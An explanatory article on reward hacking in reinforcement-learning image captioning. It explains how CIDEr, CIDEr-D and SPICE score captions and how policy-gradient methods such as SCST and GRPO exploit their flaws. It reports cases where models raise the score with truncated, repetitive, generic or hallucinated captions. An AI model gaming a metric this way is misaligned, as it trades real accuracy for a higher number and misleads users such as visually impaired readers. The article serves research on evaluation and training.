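# Reward hacking in reinforcement-learning image captioning: what CIDEr and SPICE reward and what they miss

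## Captioning, automatic scores and the meaning of reward hacking

An image captioning model takes in a picture and produces a short sentence describing it, such as "a black cat sitting on top of a red suitcase". Since about 2016, researchers have often trained these models by reinforcement learning. The model produces a caption, a program returns a number (the reward), and training makes captions with high rewards more probable. The reward is usually an automatic score for how closely the caption resembles captions that people wrote for the same image. That score can rise while the captions get no better or even get worse, which researchers call reward hacking. Captioning is a convenient example because the rewards are short published formulas and any reader can judge the captions.

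Most captioning models combine an encoder, which turns the image into a set of numbers, with a language model, which produces the caption one word at a time (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025, *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*). The language model generates each word based on the image and the words so far, and stops when it produces a symbol called an end token. General-purpose models that take both images and text now write captions too, and theirs are longer. Most experiments with CIDEr and SPICE as rewards used smaller models built only for captioning.

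People want captions for image search, medical imaging and describing images to visually impaired people, among other purposes (Albadarneh, Hammo and Al-Kadi, 2025, *Attention-Based Transformer Models for Image Captioning Across Languages*). For any of these, a caption should be correct, complete enough, fluent and specific to its image, but it is easy to achieve one of these qualities at the expense of another. *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021) presents a rating scheme built around this trade-off. Raters give a caption 1 to 5 points for precision (whether its content is true of the image) and 1 to 5 for recall (whether it covers what matters in the image). The total is the average of the two, minus deductions for faulty English, wordiness or disrespectful descriptions of people. For example, "there is something on something" earns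 5 for precision and 1 for recall.

Specificity requires a little more than recall. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Compare and Reweight*, use "distinctiveness" to mean how well a caption distinguishes its image from similar ones. A person searching a photo collection needs captions that do this. How much each quality matters depends on the user. Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021), in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, write that visually impaired people prefer correctness to coverage. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, are more cautious, citing a study in which visually impaired users differed in their preferences.

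### Reference captions and automatic scores

The human captions in this research come mostly from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs from the website Flickr. In *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) paid online workers to describe each image in a sentence of at least eight words, covering all the important parts of the scene and no unimportant details. Workers were told not to use proper names, guess about past or future events, or begin with "There is". The researchers collected five captions for most images and forty for a random 5,000 test images, because many automatic scores agree better with human judgement when they have more captions to compare against. They collected just over a million captions in total.

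These are the reference captions, and a program scores a model's caption by comparing it with them. Researchers use this method because human ratings are slow and expensive, and they may want to compare dozens of models on thousands of images. A program that checked a caption directly against an image would have to recognise the objects in the image and how they relate, which is most of the captioning problem. The people who wrote the references have already looked at the image, so the program only has to compare text with text.

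The price is that the image plays no part in the calculation. The older scores treat the references as if they reflected the image perfectly, as Sarto and colleagues point out, and references do no such thing. Five people describing a room will pick out different furniture, and something that none of them mentioned might as well not be there. Five such scores matter for what follows:

- BLEU, from machine translation, measures what share of the caption's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) also occur in a reference, with a penalty for short captions.
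- ROUGE, from text summarisation, in its COCO version measures the longest series of words that caption and reference share in the same order, gaps allowed.
- METEOR, also from machine translation, pairs up the words of caption and reference, accepting synonyms and shared stems, and takes points off when the matches lie in scattered pieces.
- CIDEr, designed for captions, measures n-gram similarity to all the references and gives most weight to n-grams that turn up in the references of few images.
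- SPICE, also designed for captions, reduces caption and references to the objects, attributes and relations they name and measures the overlap.

Papers print CIDEr on two scales. On the one adopted here, a score of 1.0 appears as 100.

### From imitating captions to chasing the score

The ordinary way to train a captioning model is to have it imitate the references. Cross-entropy training goes through a human caption word by word. At each position the model has the image and the human's words up to that point, and it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. Training then raises the probability of the word that the human actually wrote next. For a caption made of words w₁, w₂ and so on, the quantity to minimise is

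L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, image)

A word to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to this loss, and a word at 0.01 adds 4.6.

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) described a problem with this procedure that they named exposure bias. During training the model always continues a human's sentence, but in use it has to continue its own. After one odd word it is in a position that training never covered, and errors accumulate. They also objected that the loss measures the prediction of one word at a time, whereas researchers judge the finished model by BLEU or a similar score over the whole text.

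Training on the test score itself would deal with both complaints. Ordinary training cannot do this because it follows the slope of the loss, and these scores have no usable slope. A tiny change to the model's parameters usually leaves the caption and its score unchanged, but when a word does change, the score jumps. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only the scores of captions the model has produced. Ranzato and colleagues applied it to BLEU. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) applied it to CIDEr, using the method in its title (SCST). By 2023, according to *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token* (Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi, 2023), it was standard practice to train first with cross-entropy and then with SCST. The reward in the second stage is CIDEr-D, a variant of CIDEr with some defences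 against abuse.

*Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) observed that the probability a model assigns to a caption is a poor guide to what people think of it. CIDEr and SPICE are better guides, so another reason for the change was the hope that training on them would give better captions.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve the goal the reward stands for. In captioning, the reward is CIDEr, SPICE or some sum of scores, and the goal is a caption useful to a reader. In 2015, Chen and colleagues used the term "gaming" a metric for cases where a sentence that people judge poor tends to score high. The defences in CIDEr-D are meant to prevent this.

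Reward hacking requires no intention, though the word "hacking" suggests it. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an optimiser need not represent the flaw in a score. If the flaw raises scores and the optimiser keeps favouring high-scoring outputs, outputs that exploit the flaw become common.

Formal definitions of reward hacking disagree about how much damage has to occur. In these definitions, a policy is a way of producing outputs (here, a captioning model), and a proxy is the reward that stands in for the true one. Skalse and colleagues (2022), as described in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), call a proxy hackable if it ranks some policy above another that has a higher true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues require more, according to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). They call a proxy hackable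 if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, but the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also requires true quality to fall, while Wahi allows for cases in which the proxy rises and quality stays the same.

For captioning, the natural reference policy is the model after cross-entropy training. When Liu and colleagues trained that model further on a mixture of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE, human raters liked its captions better than before, so the experiment gives no sign of hacking by Laidlaw's standard. But a model can improve on average and still add a meaningless fragment to many of its captions because the fragment raises the score. The broad definition covers that case, which makes it more useful for captioning, where gains and damage often occur together.

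The "true reward" is an idealisation. In practice, human ratings take its place, and they are also uneven. Liu and colleagues had raters judge 505 human-written COCO captions, and the raters called 13% of them "bad". Some of those captions did contain mistakes, but others looked reasonable to the researchers.

### Two criteria for a metric

Liu and colleagues proposed two tests of a captioning metric. It should give high scores to captions that people consider good, and it should give high scores only to those captions. A metric can pass either test and fail the other. For example, one that gave 100 to every string of words would pass the first test without distinguishing good captions from bad ones. Liu and colleagues judged that SPICE passes the first test but fails the second.

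The usual way of checking a metric against human opinion tells us little about the second criterion. Researchers collect captions by people and by models that imitate people, have raters judge them, and see whether the scores and ratings agree. Nearly all of these captions look like something a person might write. Reinforcement learning is not limited to such captions and moves towards whatever scores high. The model of Liu and colleagues had a vocabulary of 8,855 words, which allows about 3 × 10³⁹ different ten-word captions, compared with the million or so that people wrote for COCO. The first criterion guarantees that good captions score high, but only the second guarantees that bad ones do not. If a bad caption scores even slightly above a good one, training pushes towards the bad one.

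CIDEr-D scores could disagree with human judgement even for a model that wasn't trained to maximise them. Chen and colleagues collected an extra human caption for every test image and scored it against the five references, which gave a CIDEr-D of 85.4. Liu and colleagues' model, trained with cross-entropy alone, scored 94.7 on the same test set. Yet their raters judged only 38% of its captions "not bad", against 87% of human captions (on a different sample of COCO images, so the comparison is rough).

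Better models did not close the gap. Kasai and colleagues had captions for 500 images rated, and the human captions averaged 4.56 while those from the best of four models averaged 4.25. CIDEr reversed the order, with 111.5 for the humans and 141.8 for the model. One image shows a broken fire hydrant whose spray makes a rainbow over the street. The human caption mentions the rainbow and gets full marks from the raters, and its CIDEr score is 120.5. "A red fire hydrant spewing water on a street" omits the rainbow and gets 3 out of 5 for recall, but scores 139.2. Changing "spewing" to "spraying" leaves the ratings the same and raises the score by 66 points, to 205.2. The best of the three captions therefore has the lowest score, which also counts against Liu and colleagues' view that CIDEr satisfies the first criterion.

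Several kinds of poor caption recur in work on these rewards. Some captions stop mid-phrase. *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* (Guo, Chang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "a tall building with a clock tower with a", which scores 160.1 on CIDEr. Others repeat themselves. Given a photograph of a fire engine, the SPICE-trained model of Liu and colleagues described a double-decker bus and then continued "with a bus on the street with a bus on the street". Others are so generic that they would fit many images. Wang and colleagues show two different living rooms for which an SCST-trained model gave the same caption, "a living room with a couch and a table".

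The remaining kind of error is naming things that are not in the picture. In an example from Rohrbach and colleagues, "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" scores 87 on CIDEr, although there is no bench. A caption that mentions only the woman and her phone scores 54. The model that wrote the bench caption had only cross-entropy training, so reinforcement learning did not cause this error, but Rohrbach and colleagues found that training on CIDEr frequently makes such errors more common.

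## How reinforcement learning turns a score into word choices

CIDEr and SPICE each give one number for a finished caption, but a captioning model chooses words one at a time. Reinforcement learning has to use that number to adjust about ten word choices, with no information about how each word affected the score. Captioning researchers do this with policy gradient methods, which make a sampled caption more probable in proportion to how far its reward exceeds some baseline. These methods descend from REINFORCE, an algorithm Ronald Williams published in 1992.

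### The training loop

Reinforcement learning starts from a model already trained with cross-entropy. Ranzato and colleagues never got REINFORCE to converge from a random start in a reasonable time. They explained that at each position, an untrained model is about as uncertain as a random choice among 10,000 words, so it almost never produces a caption worth rewarding. A language model they had trained on one of their datasets was about as uncertain as a random choice among 50.

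For each training image, the model samples a caption. It draws each word at random from its own probabilities, so a word with probability 0.2 comes up one time in five. Greedy decoding, the usual way of running a finished model, always takes the most probable word instead. Sampling matters because training can only reinforce captions that the model has produced.

The whole caption gets a reward r only after the model emits the end token.

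The aim is to raise the average reward of the captions the model samples, or equivalently to minimise

L = −E[r(w)]

where w is a sampled caption and E means the average over everything the model might sample. REINFORCE gives the slope of this quantity with respect to the model's parameters:

∇L = −E[r(w) ∇ log p(w | image)]

The policy-gradient formula works with scores that have no gradient, such as CIDEr, because changing the model's parameters changes how often it produces a given caption but not what that caption scores. Any program can therefore supply the score. However, a point of CIDEr gained through a quirk in how CIDEr is calculated has exactly the same effect on training as a point gained by describing the image better.

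In practice, researchers estimate the average from one or a few sampled captions per image. The log probability of a caption is the sum of the log probabilities of its words, so the update splits into one term per word, each multiplied by the same reward, r(w). This closely resembles cross-entropy training, except that the model trains on its own sampled caption instead of a human one, and the reward scales the update.

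CIDEr is never negative, which makes the bare formula awkward. It pushes up every sampled caption that scores above zero, including terrible ones, and good captions gain only because they get a larger push. Subtracting a baseline b fixes this:

∇L = −E[(r(w) − b) ∇ log p(w | image)]

Subtracting a baseline b from the score makes captions that score above b more probable and captions that score below it less probable. The baseline can be anything that does not depend on the sampled caption. It leaves the average slope unchanged because the probabilities of all captions always add up to 1, so their slopes sum to zero and the baseline's contribution cancels. A well-chosen baseline makes the estimate from a single sample much less noisy.

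In SCST, the baseline is the score of the caption that the same model produces by greedy decoding. With ŵ for that greedy caption, the estimate from one sample is

∇L ≈ −(r(w) − r(ŵ)) Σₜ ∇ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, image)

The difference in the first bracket is a single number, and it multiplies the term for every word.

### A worked example

Suppose a photograph shows a dog catching a frisbee on a beach under a grey sky. The model's greedy caption is "a dog standing on a beach", which has a CIDEr score of 0.9 (90 on the scale used in tables). Its sampled caption is "a dog catching a frisbee on a sunny beach", which scores 1.2. The captions and scores are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as in SCST.

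The weight is 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3, and it applies to every word of the sample and to the end token. "Catching" and "frisbee" presumably account for the higher score. "Sunny" is false and probably lowered the score slightly, but it gets the same weight. If the sample had scored 0.7, the weight would have been −0.2, and training would have made "dog" and "frisbee" less likely, along with every other word and the end token.

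Words with the same weight can change by different amounts. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each word in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The slope that Rennie and colleagues give at this level implies that the push on a sampled word's logit is the weight times (1 − p), where p is the probability the word already had. With a weight of 0.3, a predictable "a" with probability 0.9 gets a push of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. If "sunny" had a probability of 0.1, it would get 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, nine times as much. When a caption happens to score well, the logit of an unlikely word in it therefore rises more than those of the predictable words around it.

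### Credit for the whole caption

Credit assignment means working out which choices contributed to a reward. SCST assigns credit to the caption as a whole. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2019) object in *Self-critical n-step Training for Image Captioning* that this wrongly assumes every word contributes equally. Liu and colleagues had already made the same criticism of Ranzato and colleagues' method.

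The complaint is right about any single update, but it needs qualifying for the average over many. Suppose that after "a dog catching a frisbee on a", the model continues with "beach" 90% of the time and "sunny beach" 10% of the time, and that the caption scores 1.25 without "sunny" and 1.20 with it. When the model samples "sunny", that word's logit rises by 0.27. When it samples "beach", the weight is 0.35 and the logit of "sunny" falls by 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.035, because raising the probability of "beach" lowers the probability of the other words. The average change is 0.1 × 0.27 − 0.9 × 0.035 = −0.0045. In the long run, training does push "sunny" down, as it should, but each update that samples "sunny" pushes it up by sixty times the size of the average change.

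Because every word is credited with the whole caption's score, training can reinforce useless words along with useful ones for some time, and the probability of a word that doesn't affect the score drifts at random. These errors cancel over enough samples, so a lasting bias towards bad captions has to come from the reward. If "sunny" had raised the score by 0.05 instead of lowering it by 0.05, the average update would have been positive, and training would have steadily made the word more likely, whether or not the sun was out.

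Researchers can also estimate credit word by word, as Liu and colleagues do with Monte Carlo rollouts. After each word of the sampled caption, the model completes the sentence several times at random, and the average score of the completions estimates the value of choosing that word. A small network predicts the expected value from the model's internal state, and this prediction is the baseline. The rollouts need no extra passes through the image encoder, so training took only about twice as long as cross-entropy training.

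Gao and colleagues do not use the second network. They credit each word with the expected score after it minus the expected score before it. In the example, the expected score before "sunny" is 0.9 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 1.20 = 1.245 and the score after it is 1.20, so "sunny" gets −0.045, whereas SCST gives it +0.3. Because the estimate for a single word is noisy, they also tried crediting words in runs of two or four. When one run covers the whole caption, their method becomes SCST.

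They compared these methods on the same captioning model, which scored 102.1 on CIDEr after cross-entropy training. SCST raised the score to 112.7, and their own version of Liu and colleagues' method raised it to 113.9. Their eight variants with finer credit, two of which used whole-caption credit for part of the training, scored between 114.0 and 115.4. Finer credit therefore helps, but SCST had already produced most of the gain. All these scores are on CIDEr, the metric the models were trained to raise. Better credit assignment finds the words that raise CIDEr more efficiently, whether or not those words deserve the reward.

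### Choosing a baseline

Ranzato and colleagues' algorithm, MIXER, has a learned baseline, a linear model that predicts the final reward from the captioning model's internal state at each word. MIXER also phases in reinforcement learning gradually. At first, cross-entropy training covers all but the last two or three words of each caption. REINFORCE then takes over another two or three words at a time until it covers the whole caption. With BLEU as the reward, MIXER raised the BLEU score on COCO from 27.8 to 29.2. Liu and colleagues found MIXER fragile and needed ten runs with different settings to get its best result. Rennie and colleagues later found that the gradual schedule was unnecessary on COCO.

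SCST's greedy baseline needs one more caption per image but no extra model. It also compares each sample with the caption the model would produce in actual use. Early in training, most samples score well below the greedy caption, so the model learns mainly by making those samples less likely.

A greedy baseline also rises as the model improves, which can make reward hacking persist. If a stock phrase adds 0.05 to the score of almost any caption, samples that include it get an extra 0.05 of weight while the greedy caption lacks it. Once the greedy caption includes the phrase, that bonus disappears, but a sample that differs only by omitting the phrase gets −0.05, so training keeps the model using the phrase.

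Most of the improvement in CIDEr came from training on the metric, and using a baseline added a smaller gain. Rennie and colleagues trained one of their stronger models four times with each method, starting from a CIDEr score of about 98. The average rose to 110.4 with no baseline, 113.2 with a learned baseline and 113.8 with the greedy baseline.

*A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) computes the baseline from other sampled captions instead of the greedy caption. The model draws five captions per image, and the baseline for each is the average score of the other four. If the five score 1.2, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the best one has a baseline of 0.825 and a weight equal to the difference, 0.375. Luo measured less noise in the updates than with SCST. CIDEr rose from 126.6 to 129.6 on a Transformer model, but the average gain on another model was only 0.6 over five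 pairs of runs.

Current caption training mostly uses a close relative of this idea, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models to solve mathematical problems. The model samples a group of outputs for the same input, and each output gets the advantage

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the output receives the same A. For a group like Luo's with the five scores above, the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the best caption, which scores 0.3 above the mean, gets A = 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5.

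Dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall scale of the score differences. If the differences were ten times smaller, so that the five captions scored 0.93, 0.91, 0.90, 0.89 and 0.87, the best one would still get 1.5. When all the captions in a group are about equally good, a tiny gain from a quirk of the metric is therefore reinforced as strongly as a real improvement would be in a more varied group.

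GRPO also has two restraints that the SCST formula lacks. It clips the update, which limits how much one round of training can gain by changing a token's probability. It also adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* describes such penalties as the standard way to limit over-optimisation of a learned reward. The penalty discourages strange captions, but a large enough reward can still outweigh it.

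*RubiCap* (2026), *VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) all apply GRPO to image captioning. Their rewards come from AI models that judge the captions and have little in common with CIDEr, but each caption still gets a single number. *BalCapRL* (2026) points out that when a reward has several parts, ordinary GRPO adds them together before normalising, so two captions in a group with the same total get the same advantage, however different their strengths.

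The captions in this newer work often run to several sentences, so a single score covers far more word choices than it did in SCST. Several 2026 papers try to divide that score up again, without changing what the reward measures. *SD-GRPO* (2026) has a model describe three, five or seven photographs placed side by side, and gives each description its own advantage. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works on models that answer questions about images. It shifts the credit for a good answer towards the tokens that depend most on the image and the question, but spreads the penalty for a bad answer evenly. *ASTERISM* (2026) takes several images as input, and compares how probable each token is given all the images with how probable it is given the best single one.

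### What training on each metric did to the others

SCST's results are old, but they established the practice of training on CIDEr. Rennie and colleagues began with a simple model that compresses the whole image into one list of numbers. SCST raised this model's CIDEr score from 90.9 to 106.3 on a standard test split of 5,000 COCO images. A combination of four stronger models scored 114.7 on COCO's official test server, where the previous best was 104.9.

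Training also made the models assign much higher probabilities to the words in their captions. For a photograph of a gull-like bird over water, one group of models produced "a white bird flying over a body of water" both before and after SCST, but the typical probability per word (the geometric mean) rose from 63% to 98%. Beam search, which tracks several candidate captions instead of only the most probable one, improved the simple model's CIDEr score by about three points before SCST but did not improve it afterwards.

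Rennie and colleagues also trained the simple model on four metrics in turn and tested each version on all four:

| Trained on | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 28.6 | 24.1 | 52.3 | 90.9 |
| BLEU | 33.2 | 24.6 | 53.9 | 94.4 |
| METEOR | 25.3 | 25.9 | 51.3 | 80.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 31.6 | 24.5 | 55.4 | 97.7 |
| CIDEr | 31.9 | 25.5 | 54.3 | 106.3 |

Each version did best on the metric it was trained on, so the method does raise the score it is trained to raise. But training on METEOR raised METEOR by only 1.8 points and left the other three scores lower than before reinforcement learning, with CIDEr down by more than ten points. The version trained on CIDEr scored 0.4 points lower on METEOR than the METEOR-trained version and 25.8 points higher on CIDEr. Ranzato and colleagues had seen something similar in text summarisation, where training on a version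 of ROUGE lowered BLEU from 8.2 to 5.8.

One would expect reward hacking to produce this pattern, since the reward rises while every other measure falls. But the table is not enough to confirm it, because Rennie and colleagues reported no human ratings. In principle, METEOR might have scored those captions accurately and the other three metrics inaccurately. The lack of human ratings also limits what can be concluded from the better results in the CIDEr row. Training on CIDEr raised all four scores, which is why Rennie and colleagues concentrated on it. But all four metrics compare the caption's wording with the same references, so the scores could easily rise together for a reason that has nothing to do with the image.

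Liu and colleagues trained one version of their model on a mixture of four metrics and another on SPIDEr, which adds CIDEr and SPICE with equal weights. The mixture version scored higher on all the standard COCO metrics, including CIDEr (101.3 against 100.0). But when people rated captions for 492 test images, the share rated "not bad" was 4 percentage points higher for the SPIDEr version.

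## How CIDEr scores a caption

Researchers settled on CIDEr as a reward partly because training on it also raised the other metrics, and some still use it. It is one of the rewards in *MGRL-RSCC* (2026), a system that describes what has changed between two remote-sensing images. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed CIDEr to measure how closely a caption resembles the way most people describe an image. This is narrower than quality, and they noted that people often prefer some other description to the most typical one. To collect human judgements that matched their aim, they showed people one reference caption and two candidates, without the image, and asked which candidate was more similar to the reference.

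### The formula

CIDEr compares a caption with each reference by the n-grams they share, for runs of one to four words. It first reduces every word to its stem, so "fishes", "fishing" and "fished" all become "fish". It then counts how often each n-gram occurs in a sentence and multiplies the count by the n-gram's IDF (inverse document frequency):

IDF = log(number of images / number of images with the n-gram in at least one reference)

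In a collection of 5,000 images, an n-gram that occurs in the references of every image has an IDF of log 1 = 0. An n-gram that occurs in the references of 250 images has an IDF of log 20 = 3.0, and one that occurs in those of a single image has an IDF of log 5,000 = 8.5. CIDEr therefore gives much more weight to "frisbee" than to "a", which has almost none.

The formula would divide by zero for an n-gram that occurs in no reference. The code in RL4LMs, a library for training language models by reinforcement learning, treats such an n-gram as if it occurred in the references for one image, which gives it the highest possible weight.

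IDF values also depend on the collection, so the same caption with the same references can get different scores in different collections. In the notes on his published code, Vedantam warns that a collection with only one image gives a score of zero, because every n-gram in the references then occurs for every image. For small collections, he recommends using IDF values from COCO.

For each n-gram length n, the weighted counts of a sentence s form a list of numbers, the vector gₙ(s). CIDEr measures the similarity of two sentences by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and averages this over the m references:

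CIDErₙ(c) = (1/m) Σⱼ gₙ(c)·gₙ(sⱼ) / (‖gₙ(c)‖ ‖gₙ(sⱼ)‖)

Here c is the caption and sⱼ is the j-th reference. The dot product multiplies the two weights of each n-gram and adds up the products, and the double bars denote a vector's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The cosine is 1 if both sentences contain the same n-grams in the same proportions, and 0 if they share none that carry weight. An n-gram that occurs in only one of the sentences lengthens that sentence's vector without adding to the numerator, so the score falls both when the caption adds n-grams and when it leaves them out. Vedantam and colleagues also divide each count by the sentence's total, but this cancels in the cosine.

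The final score is the plain average over the four lengths:

CIDEr(c) = ¼ (CIDEr₁ + CIDEr₂ + CIDEr₃ + CIDEr₄)

Published code multiplies the result by 10, and tables report it multiplied by a further 100, so a caption identical to all its references would score 1,000 in a table. Real captions score far lower because references differ from one another. Even against forty references, the extra human captions that Chen and colleagues scored averaged 91.0 on the CIDEr-D variant, less than a tenth of the maximum.

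### A worked example

Suppose an image has two reference captions, "a dog catching a red frisbee" and "a dog leaps for a frisbee", and a model generates "a dog catching a frisbee". Let the IDF values be 0 for "a", 2 for "red" and "for", 3 for "dog", 4 for "frisbee", 5 for "catching" and 6 for "leaps".

For single words, the caption's vector has the entries 3 (dog), 5 (catching) and 4 (frisbee), so its length is √(9 + 25 + 16) = 7.07. The first reference has the same entries plus a 2 for "red", so its length is 7.35. The products of the matching entries add up to 9 + 25 + 16 = 50, and the similarity is 50 / (7.07 × 7.35) = 0.96. The second reference has a length of 8.06 and shares only "dog" and "frisbee" with the caption, so the products add up to 9 + 16 = 25, and the similarity is 25 / (7.07 × 8.06) = 0.44.

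For the longer n-grams, assume for simplicity that all n-grams of the same length have the same IDF. The weights then cancel, and the similarity is the number of shared n-grams divided by the square root of (n-grams in the caption × n-grams in the reference). The caption has four two-word runs and the first reference has five. They share "a dog", "dog catching" and "catching a", which gives 3 / √20 = 0.67. The other values follow in the same way:

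| Length of n-gram | First reference | Second reference | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.20 |

The last column averages 0.438, or 438 on the tables' scale. This is far above what real captions get, mainly because there are only two references and they are short and alike.

### Shared phrases and rare words

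Because CIDEr averages over references, a phrase adds to the score in proportion to how many annotators used it. In the example, "dog" adds to the similarity with both references and "catching" adds to only one. IDF gives rare words more weight, so a rare word that matches adds a lot to the numerator, but one that does not match lowers the score by making the caption's vector much longer.

Vedantam and colleagues ranked 48 human captions of a man fishing from a canoe by comparing each with the other 47, using only the single-word part of the score. "A man is fishing in a canoe on a lake" came first. "A lone fisherman in a rowboat on an empty lake" came last, one place below the nonsensical "A man is rowing a man in a river". "Lone", "fisherman" and "rowboat" are presumably rare words that few other annotators chose. *Controlling Length in Image Captioning* (2020) attributes CIDEr-D's preference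 for short, generic captions to the averaging over references.

### Truth, paraphrase and grammar

The formula doesn't use the image, so a false caption loses points only for the n-grams it doesn't share with the reference captions. In the example above, "a cat catching a red frisbee" scores 317 if "cat" has an IDF of 3. "A puppy grabbing a disc" scores 0, though it might describe the same photograph well.

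dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2021), in *CIDEr-R*, tried something similar with real IDF values and the reference "A young girl is preparing to blow out her candle". With "dog" in place of "girl", the sentence scored 537.4 on CIDEr-D. "A young girl is about to blow out her candle" scored 452.3, and a version in which she is "getting ready to blow out a candle" scored 248.7. They wrote 15 such comparisons to probe the weaknesses of metrics, and CIDEr-D gave the correct caption the higher score in one.

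These comparisons are deliberately hard. CIDEr does better when the true and false captions have the same wording apart from the error. On FOIL, a test set of correct captions paired with copies in which one noun is wrong, CIDEr picked the correct caption 85.7% of the time, according to Sarto and colleagues, the best result among the five older metrics. CIDEr has trouble when a true caption has unusual wording and a false one has familiar wording. A policy gradient compares captions of this kind, because the samples for an image differ in phrasing as well as in content. *CapProbe* (2026) adds that n-gram metrics cannot evaluate negation. For example, "a dog without a frisbee" shares most of its words with "a dog with a frisbee".

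*SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) argues that n-gram overlap is neither necessary nor sufficient for two sentences to mean the same thing, and supports this with two pairs of COCO captions. "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field" describe very different images but share the phrase "standing on top of a". "A shiny metal pot filled with some diced veggies" and "The pan on the stove has chopped vegetables in it" describe the same image but have no words in common.

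The first pair is less of a problem for CIDEr than for metrics without IDF. The captions have seven and six four-word runs and share two, so with equal weights the similarity at that length is 2 / √42 = 0.31. But "standing on top of" is common in COCO, so IDF gives it less weight. If the shared runs have half the weight of the others, the similarity falls to 0.10. IDF doesn't help the second pair, which scores zero. A paraphrase like this gets credit only if another annotator used the same words.

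Even small changes of wording are expensive. Kilickaya, Erdem and colleagues (2016), in *Re-evaluating Automatic Metrics for Image Captioning*, started from a reference about a man in a red life jacket sitting in a canoe on a lake. They scored several versions of one caption against it:

| Caption | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| "a man wearing a life jacket is in a small boat on a lake" | 219 |
| The same with "at sunset" at the end | 201 |
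| The same with the boat and lake moved to the front | 132 |
| The same with "guy" for "man" and "vest" for "jacket" | 65 |

Replacing two words with synonyms lowered the score by 70%, while adding the unsupported detail "at sunset" lowered it by only 8%. Much of the difference comes from how n-grams overlap. A word in the middle of a sentence can belong to ten n-grams (one of length 1, two of length 2, three of length 3 and four of length 4). Changing that word can break all ten, while adding words at the end breaks none. Kilickaya and colleagues suspected that unbalanced IDF weights also contributed.

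CIDEr's sensitivity to wording still affects training in recent work. *READ More than What You See* (2026) trains models to write audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. It compares CIDEr with ROUGE as the accuracy reward. When training also included a coherence reward, the model trained with CIDEr scored slightly higher on CIDEr, but the one trained with ROUGE did better on measures designed for audio description. The paper attributes this to ROUGE leaving the model freer to reword a sentence to fit its context.

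CIDEr gives some credit for grammar through its longer n-grams, but these are at most four words long. A sentence can consist of familiar four-word sequences and still be incoherent as a whole. Matching short sequences can even give nonsense a good score. For a photograph of a cow, a dog and some birds, dos Santos and colleagues wrote a nonsense caption that begins "A bird sitting on the on on on cat". It scored 201.1 on CIDEr-D, while five correct captions scored between 7.5 and 54.7. The nonsense caption was closer in length to the reference, which has more than twenty words, and this gave it a large advantage under CIDEr-D.

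*Are metrics measuring what they should?* (2022) tested word order more systematically by scrambling captions to different degrees, and found that CIDEr scores did not distinguish between the degrees. Light scrambling probably already destroys most of the longer n-grams, leaving only single words to match, whose order does not affect the score. This would also explain why the score dropped from 219 to 132 when Kilickaya and colleagues moved a phrase.

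### CIDEr-D and its defences

Vedantam and colleagues expected that systems optimised for CIDEr would some day game it, so they proposed CIDEr-D, a variant with three changes. The "D" stands for "Defended", according to Vedantam's code notes.

One change is to drop stemming, so that the wrong form of a word no longer matches the right one. With stemming, "a man fish in a canoe" scores as well as "a man fishing in a canoe", so training on the score does not teach a model to use the correct form.

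The other two changes deal with repetition. The cosine depends only on the proportions of n-grams in a sentence, so a model can gain by repeating a word that is very likely to match. For example, if the IDF is 3 for "dog", 4 for "beach" and "sofa", and 0 for the other words, the caption "a dog on a sofa" has a single-word similarity of 9 / (5 × 5) = 0.36 to the reference "a dog on a beach". In "a dog dog dog on a sofa", the entry for "dog" is 9 instead of 3, and the vector's length is √(81 + 16) = 9.85. The similarity rises to 27 / (9.85 × 5) = 0.55 because the mistaken "sofa" is now a smaller part of the vector.

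To discourage long strings of this kind, CIDEr-D multiplies the similarity by a penalty based on the difference in length between caption and reference. The penalty follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve with a width, σ, of 6 words. It is 0.99 for a difference of one word, 0.88 for three, 0.61 for six, 0.25 for ten and 0.004 for twenty.

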